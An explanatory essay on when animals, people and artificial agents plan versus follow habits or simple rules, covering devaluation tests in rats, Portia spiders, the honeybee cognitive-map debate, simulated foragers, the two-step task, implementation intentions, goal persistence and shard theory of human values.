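The rats made ill by the food they had worked for pressed less than the rats made ill by the other food. All the rats had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The rats had apparently learned separately that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad, and then combined the two. Cruse and Wehner use the ability to combine separate memories as the mark of a cognitive system, and their simulated ant lacks this ability.

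The rats might have pressed the lever less only because it reminded them of the food. Later experimenters therefore trained rats to make two responses, each for a different food, and devalued only one of the foods. The rats then made the response that had produced that food less often. This is evidence that rats predict the results of their actions, but the task requires looking only one step ahead, while planning a journey requires combining many steps.

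The experiment should also devalue one food and leave the others attractive, because a simple control system can pass a test that devalues all food at once. In Cruse and Wehner's simulated ant, for example, switching off the "forage" unit stops trips to every feeder. An ant like this would stop foraging once it was full, without predicting anything about the food.

A rat can also fail the test without acting from habit. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, trained hungry rats to press for pellets and tested them when they were less hungry. The reduced hunger had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had previously eaten the pellets while less hungry. The rats seem to have relied on a remembered value for the pellets, which they had to update by eating them. A rat that keeps pressing when full may therefore correctly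 expect a pellet but give it an outdated value.

### When an action becomes a habit

More practice doesn't always turn an action into a habit, although the usual account is that it does. In 1982, Adams reported that rats with a little training pressed the lever less after devaluation, while rats with much more training kept pressing. But Colwill and Rescorla found in 1985 that rats could remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training, and some recent experiments have found the same.

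The schedule linking presses to food also matters. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of producing food. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after an unpredictable wait, and the next press collects it. The table shows roughly how many pellets a rat would get per minute if the chance were one in ten and the wait averaged one minute.

| Presses per minute | Ratio schedule | Interval schedule |
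| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.95 |

A rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as much food on the ratio schedule, but hardly any more on the interval schedule. Rats trained on ratio schedules tend to be more sensitive to devaluation, perhaps because they get better evidence that their pressing produces the food.

Delaying the food can have a similar effect. Urcelay and Jonkman (2019) rewarded every press but made some rats wait 20 seconds for the food. Those rats later ignored devaluation, while rats that got the food immediately did not. In both cases, a weaker link between pressing and food made the rats more likely to act from habit.

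### A spider that looks before it walks

Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* may plan further ahead than a rat pressing a lever. They have excellent eyesight and hunt mainly other spiders, sometimes in the prey's own web. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* describes how *Portia fimbriata* waits until a larger web-building spider is busy wrapping an insect, then moves across the web to attack it.

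Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson tested whether *Portia* can choose a detour in advance. From a raised platform, a spider could see its prey and two routes, only one of which led to the prey. To take either route, it first had to climb down to where it could no longer see the prey. The spiders chose the complete route more often than the broken one.

A rule such as "walk towards the prey" can't explain this choice, because the spider couldn't see the prey when it set off along the route. It also hadn't tried both routes and remembered which one worked. It must have picked up useful information while looking from the platform and kept it during the climb down.

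The spider might have chosen correctly without storing or comparing both routes. Suppose it traces a walkway with its eyes, starting from the prey and turning back at any gap. Its gaze will then tend to end up at the start of the complete route, and it only needs to remember that direction and walk there after climbing down.

Even this would be more than an ant does at a barrier, because the spider rejects the broken route before walking along it. But it does so by looking at the gap, which doesn't require imagining a journey and predicting where it will end. Offering two complete routes, one much longer than the other, could test whether the spider does more than this. A spider that only checks for gaps should accept either route, while one that compares routes should take the shorter one. This assumes that shorter walkways aren't easier to see.

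Researchers also disagree about which explanation should be the default. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* argues that the default should depend on what biologists already know about the animal. For arachnids, jumping spiders have unusually large brain regions for learning and memory, and they hunt varied prey in varied places, so complex cognition would be less surprising in *Portia* than in many other spiders. This is a reason to take planning seriously, but testing for it still requires an experiment in which the gap-checking rule gives the wrong answer.

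### Do honeybees have a map?

The longest argument about insect planning concerns honeybees. *The cognitive map debate in insects* (Dhein, 2023) traces it through the careers of Rüdiger Wehner, who mainly studied desert ants, and Randolf Menzel, who mainly studied honeybees. The two trained under the same mentor at the same time. In 1990 they wrote together that neither insect has a cognitive map, but Menzel later changed his mind about bees.

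According to Dhein, the two sides largely agree about what a map would be. Menzel's side holds that a bee combines what it knows about its surroundings into one map-like representation and uses it to decide where to go. Wehner's side holds that the information stays in separate systems, each with its own task, and that the bee's course comes from weighing and combining their outputs.

Menzel's group attached radar transponders to bees, caught them at a feeder or as they left the hive, and released them somewhere else. Bees from a regular feeder first flew the course that would have taken them home if nobody had moved them. They then searched in loops. Finally, many flew fairly directly to the hive from places where they couldn't have seen it, and some went to the feeder first. Menzel's group argued that these bees had worked out where they were on a mental map.

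Cruse and Wehner answered with their simulated bee, which has no map. They reasoned that if a decentralised network could reproduce the behaviour, researchers could drop the map as an unnecessarily complex explanation. Their bee reproduced the first two stages, but it got home only when it came across a familiar route landmark by chance.

The dispute therefore depends mainly on the final flight home. Cruse and Wehner's explanation would be enough if bees set off only from places on their usual routes. If they can set off from almost anywhere they have flown, they need something more, but this could be a set of views that each point towards the hive. The views bees store on learning flights around the hive may guide them home from well beyond the places they remember, as in Le Möel and Wystrach's simulated ant.

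A 2023 experiment by Wang, Menzel and colleagues is harder to explain in this way. A returning honeybee's waggle dance indicates the direction and distance of food from the hive. After bees had followed a dance, the team caught them as they left the hive and released them elsewhere.

Suppose the dance indicates food 300 metres east of the hive, and the team releases a bee 200 metres north of the hive. If the bee treats the dance only as a flying instruction, it will fly 300 metres east and search 200 metres north of the food. If it has a map, it can locate both itself and the food and fly south-east. The real bees did something in between. The danced direction and distance influenced their initial flight, but the release site also affected their course, and their later searches were biased towards the food's true position.

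To aim for the food's true position, a bee would have to combine its own position with the food location indicated by the dance. The bee in Cruse and Wehner's model can't do this because it has no way to subtract one stored position from another. But a bee released to the north that drifted towards the hive would also get closer to the food's true position. Releasing bees on several sides of the hive helps to separate the two explanations, especially at sites where the hive and the food lie in very different directions from the release site.

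Wehner and his colleagues kept developing models without a map after 2011, and neither side has conceded. Dhein thinks the argument has lasted because the groups have different aims, methods and preferred study animals. These differences can make comparisons between species misleading. For example, the philosophers Knoll and Rey tentatively concluded that honeybees have a richer kind of mental representation than desert ants. But they relied on work from Menzel's side for the bees and Wehner's side for the ants, so they may have found a difference between research groups rather than between insects.

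Even if bees do have a map, they may not plan with it.

### Artificial foragers with nothing built in to plan

Researchers can record every part of an artificial neural network, which they can't do with a bee's brain. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained neural-network agents to survive in a simulated world of 96 by 96 squares. Each agent could see only the 9 by 11 squares around it and had to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. It earned rewards for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half their maximum.

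The network had a recurrent memory, which carries information from one step to the next. It had no planning module and no built-in model for predicting the effects of its actions. Training strengthened behaviour that led to more reward.

In a new arena, the trained agents first explored in widening loops, rather like a lost ant. They then returned to food patches by direct routes, preferring patches where they had seen more food and met fewer predators. Networks without recurrent memory did much worse.

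The team could also use an agent's network activity to predict, better than chance, its position 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. They took this as evidence of memory and implicit planning.

The agents may not have been planning, though. If you knew an ant's position, speed and home vector, you could predict where it would be 50 steps later, even though the ant doesn't compare routes. The agents may also have stored their position and a direction of travel, or learned a regular circuit of patches. To show planning, the team would need to find activity that represented a route the agent considered and rejected.

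The team trained the networks to seek reward and also to report their current position relative to their starting point, which is much like giving them a path integrator. When the networks weren't trained to report their position, the team could no longer predict past or future positions better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas, though not in small ones. Reward alone therefore didn't produce the internal signal that the team used as evidence of planning.

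A devaluation test would be useful here. Experimenters could teach an agent, far from any patch, that one kind of food had become poisonous, and then see whether it immediately avoided patches where it remembered finding that food.

### When planning pays

In *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It*, Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026) asked when an agent with a map and a planner would beat one with simple rules. Each simulated day, an agent started in the middle of a 15 by 15 grid and had to reach food in a corner. Barriers filled 30% of the squares, and about a tenth of the barriers moved each night. The agent could see only the four squares next to it, and 2% of its moves went wrong.

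The team built several kinds of agent:

- The greedy agent could smell which moves would bring it closer to the food. When barriers blocked those moves, it wandered at random for a while, without stepping straight back if it could avoid it.
- A second greedy agent explored instead of wandering, by moving to whichever neighbouring square it had visited least that day.
- The route follower remembered what it had done at each square the day before and did the same again.
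- The planner couldn't smell the food. It remembered what it had seen over the last few days, built a map, searched it for a path and planned again if the path failed.

The route follower and the planner also explored the least-visited squares when they had no usable route. The table shows the number of steps to the food in 50 environments over 20 days.

| Agent | Average | Typical day (median) | Worst day |
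| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy, wandering | 200 | 37 | 3,300 |
| Greedy, exploring | 99 | 33 | 1,800 |
| Route follower | 209 | 155 | 1,700 |
| Planner | 80 | 35 | 1,700 |
| Perfect knowledge of the grid | 15.5 | 14 | 51 |

On a typical day, the greedy agents did about as well as the planner. The wandering agent had a much worse average because it sometimes spent thousands of steps around dead ends. Better exploration removed most of this disadvantage. The planner's average also includes the first day, when it had to find the food without smelling it. Without the first day or so, its average fell to 50.

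The planner's lead over the wandering agent grew with the size of the grid and the number of barriers. When moves never went wrong, the wandering agent eventually needed more than 30 times as many steps as the planner in the largest grids. A longer journey through more barriers includes more dead ends, and an agent that remembers dead ends can avoid them the next day.

The planner also did better when the world stayed the same, with no moving barriers and no faulty moves. It averaged 18 steps, compared with 39 for the route follower and 70 for the exploring greedy agent. The route follower repeated many of the unnecessary turns in a successful path, whereas the planner could combine parts of different trips into a path it had never taken.

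Faulty moves had the opposite effect. The planner tracked its position by path integration, so each error could make it record a barrier in the wrong square or follow its plan from the wrong place. The greedy agent's sense of smell gave it a new, accurate direction at every step. As the team made faulty moves more common, the planner lost its advantage and the wandering agent eventually won, especially on larger grids, where errors had longer to build up. The team never added errors to the smell, which favored the greedy agent.

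The planner could cope with a changing world if the changes followed a pattern that its memory could capture. The team moved the food between corners from day to day and varied how many days the planner could remember. They set up these tests so that no moves went wrong, and averaged the results over the last 10 of 30 days.

| Days remembered | Two corners in turn | Four corners in turn | Four corners at random |
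| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 178 | 182 | 179 |
| 2 | 28 | 192 | 165 |
| 5 | 35 | 33 | 159 |
| 10 | 30 | 41 | 129 |

The wandering greedy agent needed about 160 steps in these tests. When the food alternated between two corners, the planner needed to remember two days to do better than the greedy agent. When the food cycled through four corners, two days of memory weren't enough, but five were. When the food moved at random among four corners, even five days of memory gave the planner almost no advantage.

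Planning therefore outperforms heuristics most clearly when the goal is far away, dead ends are common, the agent knows its position accurately and past experience still predicts present conditions. It also does better when a reward has changed value and the agent has not yet acted to get it again, as in the rat experiments. Planning may help very little when the goal is near or a reliable cue points to it.

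The size of the planner's advantage also depends on which agents it is compared with. None of the greedy agents followed walls or stored a record of their progress, although Lumelsky and Stepanov had proved that a robot that does both can escape any dead end on a flat surface. Such an agent might have avoided many of the disastrous days. Madani and colleagues also ignored the time and energy that planning takes, which would matter to an ant on hot sand.

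## Habits, if-then rules and persistence in people

People can plan, so psychologists ask how often they do. A woman who drives to work by her usual road, or finishes a dull novel because she has already started it, is pursuing a goal, but she may not be comparing alternatives.

### A game with two steps

The simplest alternative to planning is to repeat whatever was rewarded last time. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a game in which repeating and planning lead to different choices. Seventeen people each played 201 rounds in a brain scanner.

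In each round, the player first chose between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A led to one coloured screen (say, pink) 70% of the time and to another (say, blue) 30% of the time. With symbol B, these odds were reversed. Each screen offered two further options, which paid money or nothing. The chance of a payment from each of the four options drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so players had to keep learning.

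Rare transitions distinguish the two strategies. Suppose a player chooses A, lands unexpectedly on the blue screen and wins. She will choose A again if she repeats what was rewarded, but B if she uses what she knows about the game, because the blue screen now looks better and B usually leads to it.

| Last round | Repeating what was rewarded | Using a model of the game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual screen, won | Same symbol | Same symbol |
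| Rare screen, won | Same symbol | Other symbol |
| Usual screen, lost | Other symbol | Other symbol |
| Rare screen, lost | Other symbol | Same symbol |

Researchers call the first strategy model-free and the second model-based. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* gives equations for both. In the simplest version of the model-free strategy, the player stores a value for each symbol and updates it after choosing that symbol:

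new value = old value + α (reward − old value)

Here the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If A's value and α are both 0.5, a win on any screen raises A's value to 0.75.

A model-based player instead works out each symbol's value from the screens it leads to:

value of A = 0.7 × pink + 0.3 × blue

value of B = 0.3 × pink + 0.7 × blue

where "pink" and "blue" are the values of the best option on each screen. If these are 0.6 and 0.5, A is worth 0.57 and B is worth 0.53, so the player chooses A. If she then lands on blue and wins, the value of blue might rise to 0.75. A is now worth about 0.65 and B about 0.71, so she switches.

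The model-based strategy is planning on a very small scale, because the player predicts where each choice will lead. A model-free player also compares two numbers, but they reflect only how much reward has followed each symbol in the past, so the comparison is closer to arbitration between responses of different strengths.

The players' choices reflected both strategies. They were more likely to repeat a choice after a win, as the model-free strategy predicts, but this effect depended on whether the transition had been usual or rare, as the model-based strategy predicts. Daw and colleagues fitted a weighted mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices. The median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based, but people varied a lot. The middle half of the group had model-based weights between 29% and 59%.

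*Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* points out that players had little to gain from using a model in the original game, and that a newer version rewards it more. The 39% figure therefore doesn't show that people plan 39% of the time.

The model-free weight may not measure habit either. Two studies compared people's play in the two-step game with their response to outcome devaluation, the test for habits described in the previous section. People who relied more on a model were better at giving up a response once its outcome had lost its value, but model-free scores didn't predict how well people did this.

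In the brain scans, Daw and colleagues also found that learning signals in the lower (ventral) part of the striatum reflected both strategies, in proportions that matched each person's choices. Many researchers had assumed that these signals were purely model-free. Daw and colleagues suggested that a planner might train a simpler system, which would store the planner's choices and later carry them out without further planning.

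### Trying to create a habit

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that they had turned an action into a habit by making people practise it. Their 31 participants spent either one day or three pressing keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, people with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while people with three days kept pressing for it.

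*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce such an effect. The last two closely copied Tricomi's experiment.

| Task | People | Less training | More training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
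| Press a key to earn coins | 43 | 32 trials per picture | 160 trials per picture |
| Press keys for snacks (New York) | 64 | 1,897 presses on average | 8,642 presses on average |
| Press keys for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | 2,105 presses on average | 11,407 presses on average |

In the shock experiment, the team disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told participants that this wrist was now safe. Their responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the other wrist. Extra training made no significant difference. For the coins and snacks, the data were about four times as likely if training had no effect on people's sensitivity to devaluation as if it had one. The shock and noise experiments were less conclusive, although people with 96 trials of noise training adjusted about as well as people with four.

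The training may have been too short. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, ranging from 18 to 254. They also suggest that people can easily override a habit in a quiet laboratory, and that the noise and stress of the brain scanner in Tricomi's experiment may have made overriding it harder. But another team later repeated the experiment in a scanner and still found no effect of training.

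Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration*, ran the snack experiment in several laboratories and also found no effect of longer training. However, most people in both groups barely changed their responses after eating their fill. Pool and colleagues therefore proposed that one day of training on this task is enough to form habits, so further training adds nothing.

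Alternatively, someone who is full of crisps may keep pressing because she is still pursuing a goal, which is to win more to eat later. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The evaluation of devaluation* by replacing the snacks with diamonds and gold bars that were worth money. After training, they told the 107 participants that one of the two would now cost them money.

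This time 71 people clearly adjusted their responses, and most of the other 36 adjusted at least a little. The 71 included 40 of the 52 people trained for three days but only 31 of the 55 trained for one day, the opposite of what habit formation predicts. People who still found the devalued item relatively pleasant changed their responses less, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed Pool's data. The correlations were fairly weak (0.32 in the new experiment and 0.20 in Pool's), so remaining appetite probably isn't the only reason some people adjusted less. But the pattern still casts doubt on the idea that most of Pool's participants had formed a habit in a day.

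### When habits do appear

Experimenters have had more success inducing habits when they moved the task out of the laboratory or made it harder for people to think. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) used a game played on phones in daily life. Players who trained longer were less sensitive to devaluation, as the theory predicts. But the more engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, although they had practised more and earned more rewards.

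*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) produced inflexible responses in a game lasting about an hour. But the researchers had to exclude about half the participants from one experiment and 30% from another, and they hadn't yet tested whether behavior in the game predicts everyday habits.

People can be more likely to follow a habit when they have little time to respond. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026), participants trained for six days to press a particular key for each picture. The experimenters then changed the correct keys for some pictures and varied how long people had to prepare each response. With 0.8 to 1.1 seconds to prepare, people pressed the old key about 27 percentage points less often than they did with 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. It seems that the old response was ready first and that people could replace it if they had another half a second. But extra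 time made no such difference when the experimenters devalued an outcome instead of changing the keys.

These results could explain why ordinary devaluation tests often miss habits. If a person has both a habit and a goal, and time to consider the goal, her behaviour will look goal-directed however strong the habit is. The tests therefore can't show that habits play little part in daily life, where people are often distracted or in a hurry.

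De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there. The habit did not predict how much stale popcorn people ate in a meeting room. People presumably didn't enjoy stale popcorn more in the cinema, so the surroundings seem to have triggered the eating. An ant behaves similarly when it keeps going round a trap that experimenters have covered.

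### Rules set in advance

People can also use situations as triggers on purpose. An implementation intention is a rule, decided in advance, that says "if X happens, I will do Y". For example, someone whose goal is to eat less sugar might decide, "If the waiter brings the dessert menu, I will order coffee." The rule covers a moment when the goal is likely to fail and specifies what to do then. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer introduced the idea in the 1990s.

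*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 independent tests of if-then plans. On average, people with these plans did better than the comparison groups by 0.65 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan would do better than about 74% of people without one. The plans helped people start on a goal, protect it from distractions and abandon an approach that was failing.

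*The When and How of Planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2024) extended the analysis to 642 tests. The effects of if-then plans ranged from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome, and were larger when people were highly motivated. If-then plans therefore seem to help people act on goals they already care about, but not to substitute for motivation.

Strong habits are harder to change with if-then plans. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* (2020) describes a study by Webb and colleagues in which people spent five days learning to detect a target automatically. If-then plans disrupted this new response but didn't break smoking habits. In another experiment, Verhoeven and colleagues asked people to stop responding to a picture when its outcome lost its value. Plans tied to the picture ("if I see this picture, I will not press") reduced mistakes more than plans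 tied to the outcome ("I will not press for this outcome").

This difference makes sense if the situation itself triggers the planned response. A person with a plan about the outcome must see the picture, remember what it leads to and then recall that she no longer wants it. With a plan about the picture, she doesn't need to remember what it leads to.

An if-then plan combines planning with a heuristic. The person first predicts where she might fail and chooses a response. Later, the situation triggers that response without her having to compare it with alternatives. An observer who saw only the response would see a simple rule and no sign of the planning that produced it.

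Daw and colleagues' suggestion has the same structure, with a simple system memorising a planner's advice, but an if-then rule doesn't need training. An ant must walk past a bush before it can learn which way to turn there, but a person can make a rule for a restaurant she has never visited. Lumelsky and Stepanov similarly worked out a wall-following rule that would get their imaginary robot past obstacles they had never seen.

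A rule of this kind can still be wrong for the situation that triggers it. Someone who has decided to take the bus whenever it rains may walk to the stop during a bus strike. She then has to notice the failure and think again, because the rule doesn't include her reason for taking the bus.

### Sticking with a goal

People also resist changing the goal itself. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) describes an experiment that found this resistance even when people had invested nothing. The usual explanation is the sunk-cost effect, which applies only when people have already spent time or money that they can't get back. In the experiment, adults and children chose between two goals to pursue later. Some learned what each goal would require before they chose, and others learned it afterwards. Those who had already chosen tended to stay with their choice, even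 though they hadn't started on it.

In an earlier experiment by Holton, O'Reilly and their co-workers, participants progressed step by step towards a chosen goal in a game that continually showed them how much that goal and the alternatives were worth. These values changed independently, so it was sometimes best to give up the goal, and the progress made towards it, for a better one. People stayed with their goals longer than was best for their earnings.

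They seem to have done this partly by paying less attention to the alternatives. The further people got towards a goal, the less notice they took of what the alternatives were worth. They still responded when their current goal lost value, so a fall in its value had more effect than an equal rise in the value of an alternative. The team also tested how well people could report visual details irrelevant to the current decision, and the most committed people were worst at reporting details linked to the alternatives.

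The same study found that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead involved in judging value, were less committed to their goals and did better at the game. This is good evidence that commitment hurt performance in the game, but it doesn't show that people with this damage would do better outside it.

Holton and colleagues argue that stubbornness is often useful in daily life. Someone who has decided to cook lasagne can concentrate on finding the ingredients instead of reconsidering every other recipe. Paying less attention to other food also makes her less likely to give in to a takeaway she would later regret. Her flatmate can buy the pasta on the way home without worrying that the plan will change.

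A chosen goal can also motivate people when the real benefit is too distant to guide each step. People may join a football game to get exercise or see their friends, but once it begins they try to score. They can remain attached to scoring after their reasons for playing no longer apply, so a useful mechanism might produce behaviour that looks irrational.

These are plausible reasons for stubbornness to exist, but they don't show that people have the right amount of it. If stubbornness is well adjusted, people should be more stubborn when temptation is likely or when reconsidering takes a lot of time or effort. Holton and colleagues list this as an open question.

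People who persist with a goal still need some way to give it up. Holton and colleagues suggest that people compare their current goal with a stored standard, such as their usual rate of progress, and reconsider only if it falls short. In models of foraging, animals similarly leave a feeding patch when it becomes worse than average. Using a stored standard takes much less effort than constantly comparing every available goal. The suggestion also fits the finding that people notice bad news about their current goal more than good news about another.

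People still plan, however. They are often flexible about how to reach a goal but rigid about the goal itself. James's Romeo, for example, still wants Juliet when a wall separates them, and looks for a way over it. Holton and colleagues cite a study in which people tended to choose goals by a simple process, repeating what had been rewarded, and then used a model of the task to plan how to reach them.

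### Momentum and goals of one's own

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided which goals were available and when people had to choose between them. People had more freedom in the experiments in Sneha Aenugu's doctoral thesis, defended at Caltech in May 2026. *Building agency* (Aenugu, 2027) describes games inspired by board games in which players set their own goals and switched between them whenever they liked. Some goals lost value during play, so players had to weigh finishing what they had started against switching goals.

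Players persisted with goals for too long here as well. Aenugu explains this with a quantity called goal momentum, which combines how much progress a player has made with how fast she is making it. Holton and colleagues describe it as a product, like momentum in physics:

momentum = progress × rate of progress

Suppose one goal is 60% complete and advances by 5 percentage points per turn, while another is 20% complete and advances by 10. Their momentums are 60 × 5 = 300 and 20 × 10 = 200, so a player guided by momentum prefers the first goal, which is further along, even though both would take eight more turns to finish.

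Aenugu reports that momentum explains people's over-persistence better than the alternatives she tested, and that it gives a reasonable estimate of how long a goal will take. She also found that it explains how people persist with smaller goals inside larger ones. A player can estimate momentum from her recent progress without imagining the moves that remain. She may still have to plan those moves to reach the goal, so the theory mainly explains how people choose what to work on.

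### Goals outside awareness

The players in Aenugu's games knew what they were trying to do, but Bargh, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2001) claimed in *The Automated Will* that people can also pursue a goal without knowing that anything has activated it. They gave some participants a puzzle containing words such as "succeed" and "achieve", meant to activate a goal of performing well, and gave others a puzzle with neutral words.

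People who had seen words related to achievement did better on later puzzles. In another experiment, people who had seen such words were more likely to keep working after being told over an intercom to stop. When people were interrupted before finishing a task, those who had seen the words were also more likely to return to it rather than switch to a more enjoyable one. Bargh and colleagues argued that these responses are signs of a goal, because if the words merely made an idea easier to think of, their influence should fade with time rather than last through an interruption.

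Later evidence is mixed. Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013) report two failed replications in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*. One repeated the experiment in which achievement words had improved performance, and found no improvement. Neither repeated the experiments on ignoring a stop signal or resuming an interrupted task.

Weingarten, Chen and colleagues (2016) were more favourable to the idea in *From Primed Concepts to Action*. They combined 352 effects from 133 studies of how briefly presented or incidental words influence behaviour, and found an average effect size of about 0.35. The effect was larger when the words related to something people valued, as we would expect if the words activate a goal. But an average across many kinds of words and behaviour can't show that the particular effects Bargh and colleagues reported are reliable.

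The claim that unnoticed goals survive interruption therefore has weaker support than the claim that words can nudge behaviour. Even if true, it wouldn't show that people reach such goals without planning, because the participants knew they were solving a puzzle and could think about the next word as much as they liked, even without knowing why they were trying so hard.

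## Shard theory: human values as learned, context-triggered responses

Experiments on habits and goals usually begin with something people already want, such as a snack or a high score. Shard theory tries to explain where such wants come from. AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in a September 2022 online essay, *The shard theory of human values*. They argued that human values are "contextually activated heuristics" that people learn with the help of a few simple inborn rewards. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those where it previously led to reward.

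Turner was then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) illustrates the theory with friendship. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as deciding to meet or to tell a joke, and similar situations become more likely to prompt such thoughts. Pope and Turner hoped that understanding this process in people would help developers use rewards to give AI systems good values.

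### From a reflex to a plan

Pope and Turner assume three things about the brain. The fine wiring of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts out mostly random. The brain constantly learns to predict what it will sense next. And when something rewarding happens, the brain strengthens the thoughts and actions that led up to it. They then use the example of a baby who discovers juice.

The baby waves her arms about, happens to grab a juice pouch and tastes the juice. An inborn circuit responds to the sugar, and her brain strengthens whatever she was just doing. After enough of these accidents, she learns to grab any juice pouch in front of her and drink. This is a heuristic in the sense used so far, and it does nothing when no pouch is in view.

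Meanwhile, the baby is learning to keep track of things she can't see. One day she happens to turn round when there is juice behind her. Seeing the pouch triggers her old grabbing response, and she drinks. The reward now strengthens turning round as well as grabbing, but only in situations where she believes there is juice behind her, so her response begins to depend on a model of where the juice is.

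The same process can produce planning. The baby has already learned to predict how her view will change when she moves. A rule such as "if this movement will bring juice into view, make it" can use those predictions, and reward strengthens the rule whenever it works. With many such rules, the baby can plan crudely. The juice shard is all the responses that developed around drinking juice, from the first grab onwards.

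Pope and Turner argue that this shard steers the baby towards juice rather than towards reward itself, because the thoughts that the reward strengthened were about juice. This could explain why someone who has never taken cocaine can know that it is intensely rewarding and still not want any. The drug has never strengthened any of her responses.

Critics reply that a learner trained on enough different tasks will end up pursuing reward itself. A learner that pursues something usually found alongside reward will fail on some of the tasks, so one that pursues reward directly will do better. This objection seems stronger for AI systems trained on a huge range of tasks than for a baby with a juice pouch.

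### Bidding for plans

A child soon has many shards, and they can conflict. If she kept turning back and forth between the juice and an adult she likes, she would get neither. Pope and Turner describe the solution as a kind of bidding. Each active shard makes her more likely to choose plans that her model of the world predicts will lead to the shard's object. It does this in whatever ways have worked before, perhaps by bringing juice to mind at the right moment.

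Suppose there is juice on one side of a room and the child's grandmother is on the other. If the child averaged the two directions, as ants do with a home vector and a familiar view, she would end up in the middle of the room. Bids for whole plans, rather than for directions, can avoid this. The numbers below are invented.

| Plan | Bid from the juice shard | Bid from the company shard | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
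| Drink the juice alone | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Go to her grandmother | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Take the juice to her grandmother | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 |

The third plan wins although neither shard alone would have ranked it above the others. If the juice were in the fridge and nobody had mentioned it, the juice shard would be inactive and the child would go to her grandmother. Pope and Turner don't specify how bids combine, and adding them is only the simplest possibility.

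A lamprey, a primitive fish, seems to use a simpler kind of bidding. In *The Hungry Brain*, the neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet describes how separate regions of its brain each specialise in one behaviour, such as fleeing a predator or building a nest. Each region sends a signal to the striatum, which lets the region with the strongest signal take control. These bids are for behaviours, so the lamprey doesn't need to predict where a plan would lead. The motivation units in Cruse and Wehner's simulated ant also compete without predicting anything.

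A shard that influences plans can also keep other shards from becoming active. Someone who wants to be healthy may choose a way home that avoids the sweet shop. Her shard for sweets then gets neither a trigger nor a reward, while the health shard may grow stronger. As a toy model, suppose that when two shards disagree, the chance that the first one decides is

e^(*s*₁) / (e^(*s*₁) + e^(*s*₂))

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their strengths. Equal shards each decide half the time. If the health shard gains 3 units while the other stays the same, it decides about 95% of the time. Supporters of the theory expect shards that plan ahead to gain control in roughly this way.

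### Many motives, but still a planner

Pope and Turner describe values as heuristics, but in their theory people still plan. They write that the juice shard bids for plans that involve drinking juice "according to the world model", and the final plan has to reconcile the active shards. An adult therefore chooses among plans by their predicted results, which is central search, but her planning doesn't all serve a single goal.

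The baby's first grab is different because it needs no prediction. The theory therefore proposes how planning could grow out of heuristics. It allows for old reflexes to survive alongside planning, but it isn't evidence that adults can manage without planning. The experiments on habits are better evidence of how often people rely on such reflexes.

Supporters don't always agree on how much an individual shard can do, though people still plan in both of the versions described here. LessWrong's *Shard Theory* suggests that shards in a large neural network could be intelligent enough to negotiate with one another. To negotiate, a shard would presumably have to predict what the others will do, so this version adds planners. By contrast, the comments on *Shard Theory: is it true for humans?* discuss a claim that shards can't hide complex computations, because those pass through consciousness.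 One commenter agreed, but wondered whether people who hold two contradictory views might have competing shards.

The idea of a divided mind is much older than shard theory. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI researcher Marvin Minsky described a mind made of simple agents, none of them intelligent alone. An agent called Builder, for example, stacks a child's blocks by calling on other agents that see and grasp. If an agent's helpers stay in conflict for too long, it loses control to a rival. The psychiatrist George Ainslie described a conflict between a person's present and future selves. In his account, the pull of a reward is roughly its size divided by (1 + *k* × delay), where *k* measures impatience. If a person's *k* is 1 per day, a reward of 10 today has a pull of 10 and a reward of 15 tomorrow has a pull of 7.5, so she takes the 10. If both rewards are ten days further away, their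 pulls are about 0.91 and 1.25, and she would rather wait for the 15. Her present self must therefore bargain with a future self who will change her mind, for example by treating one lapse as a precedent for many more. A LessWrong post suggests that negotiation between shards might explain the same weakness of will. Shard theory adds that the competing parts form through rewards in particular situations.

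### How much is inborn?

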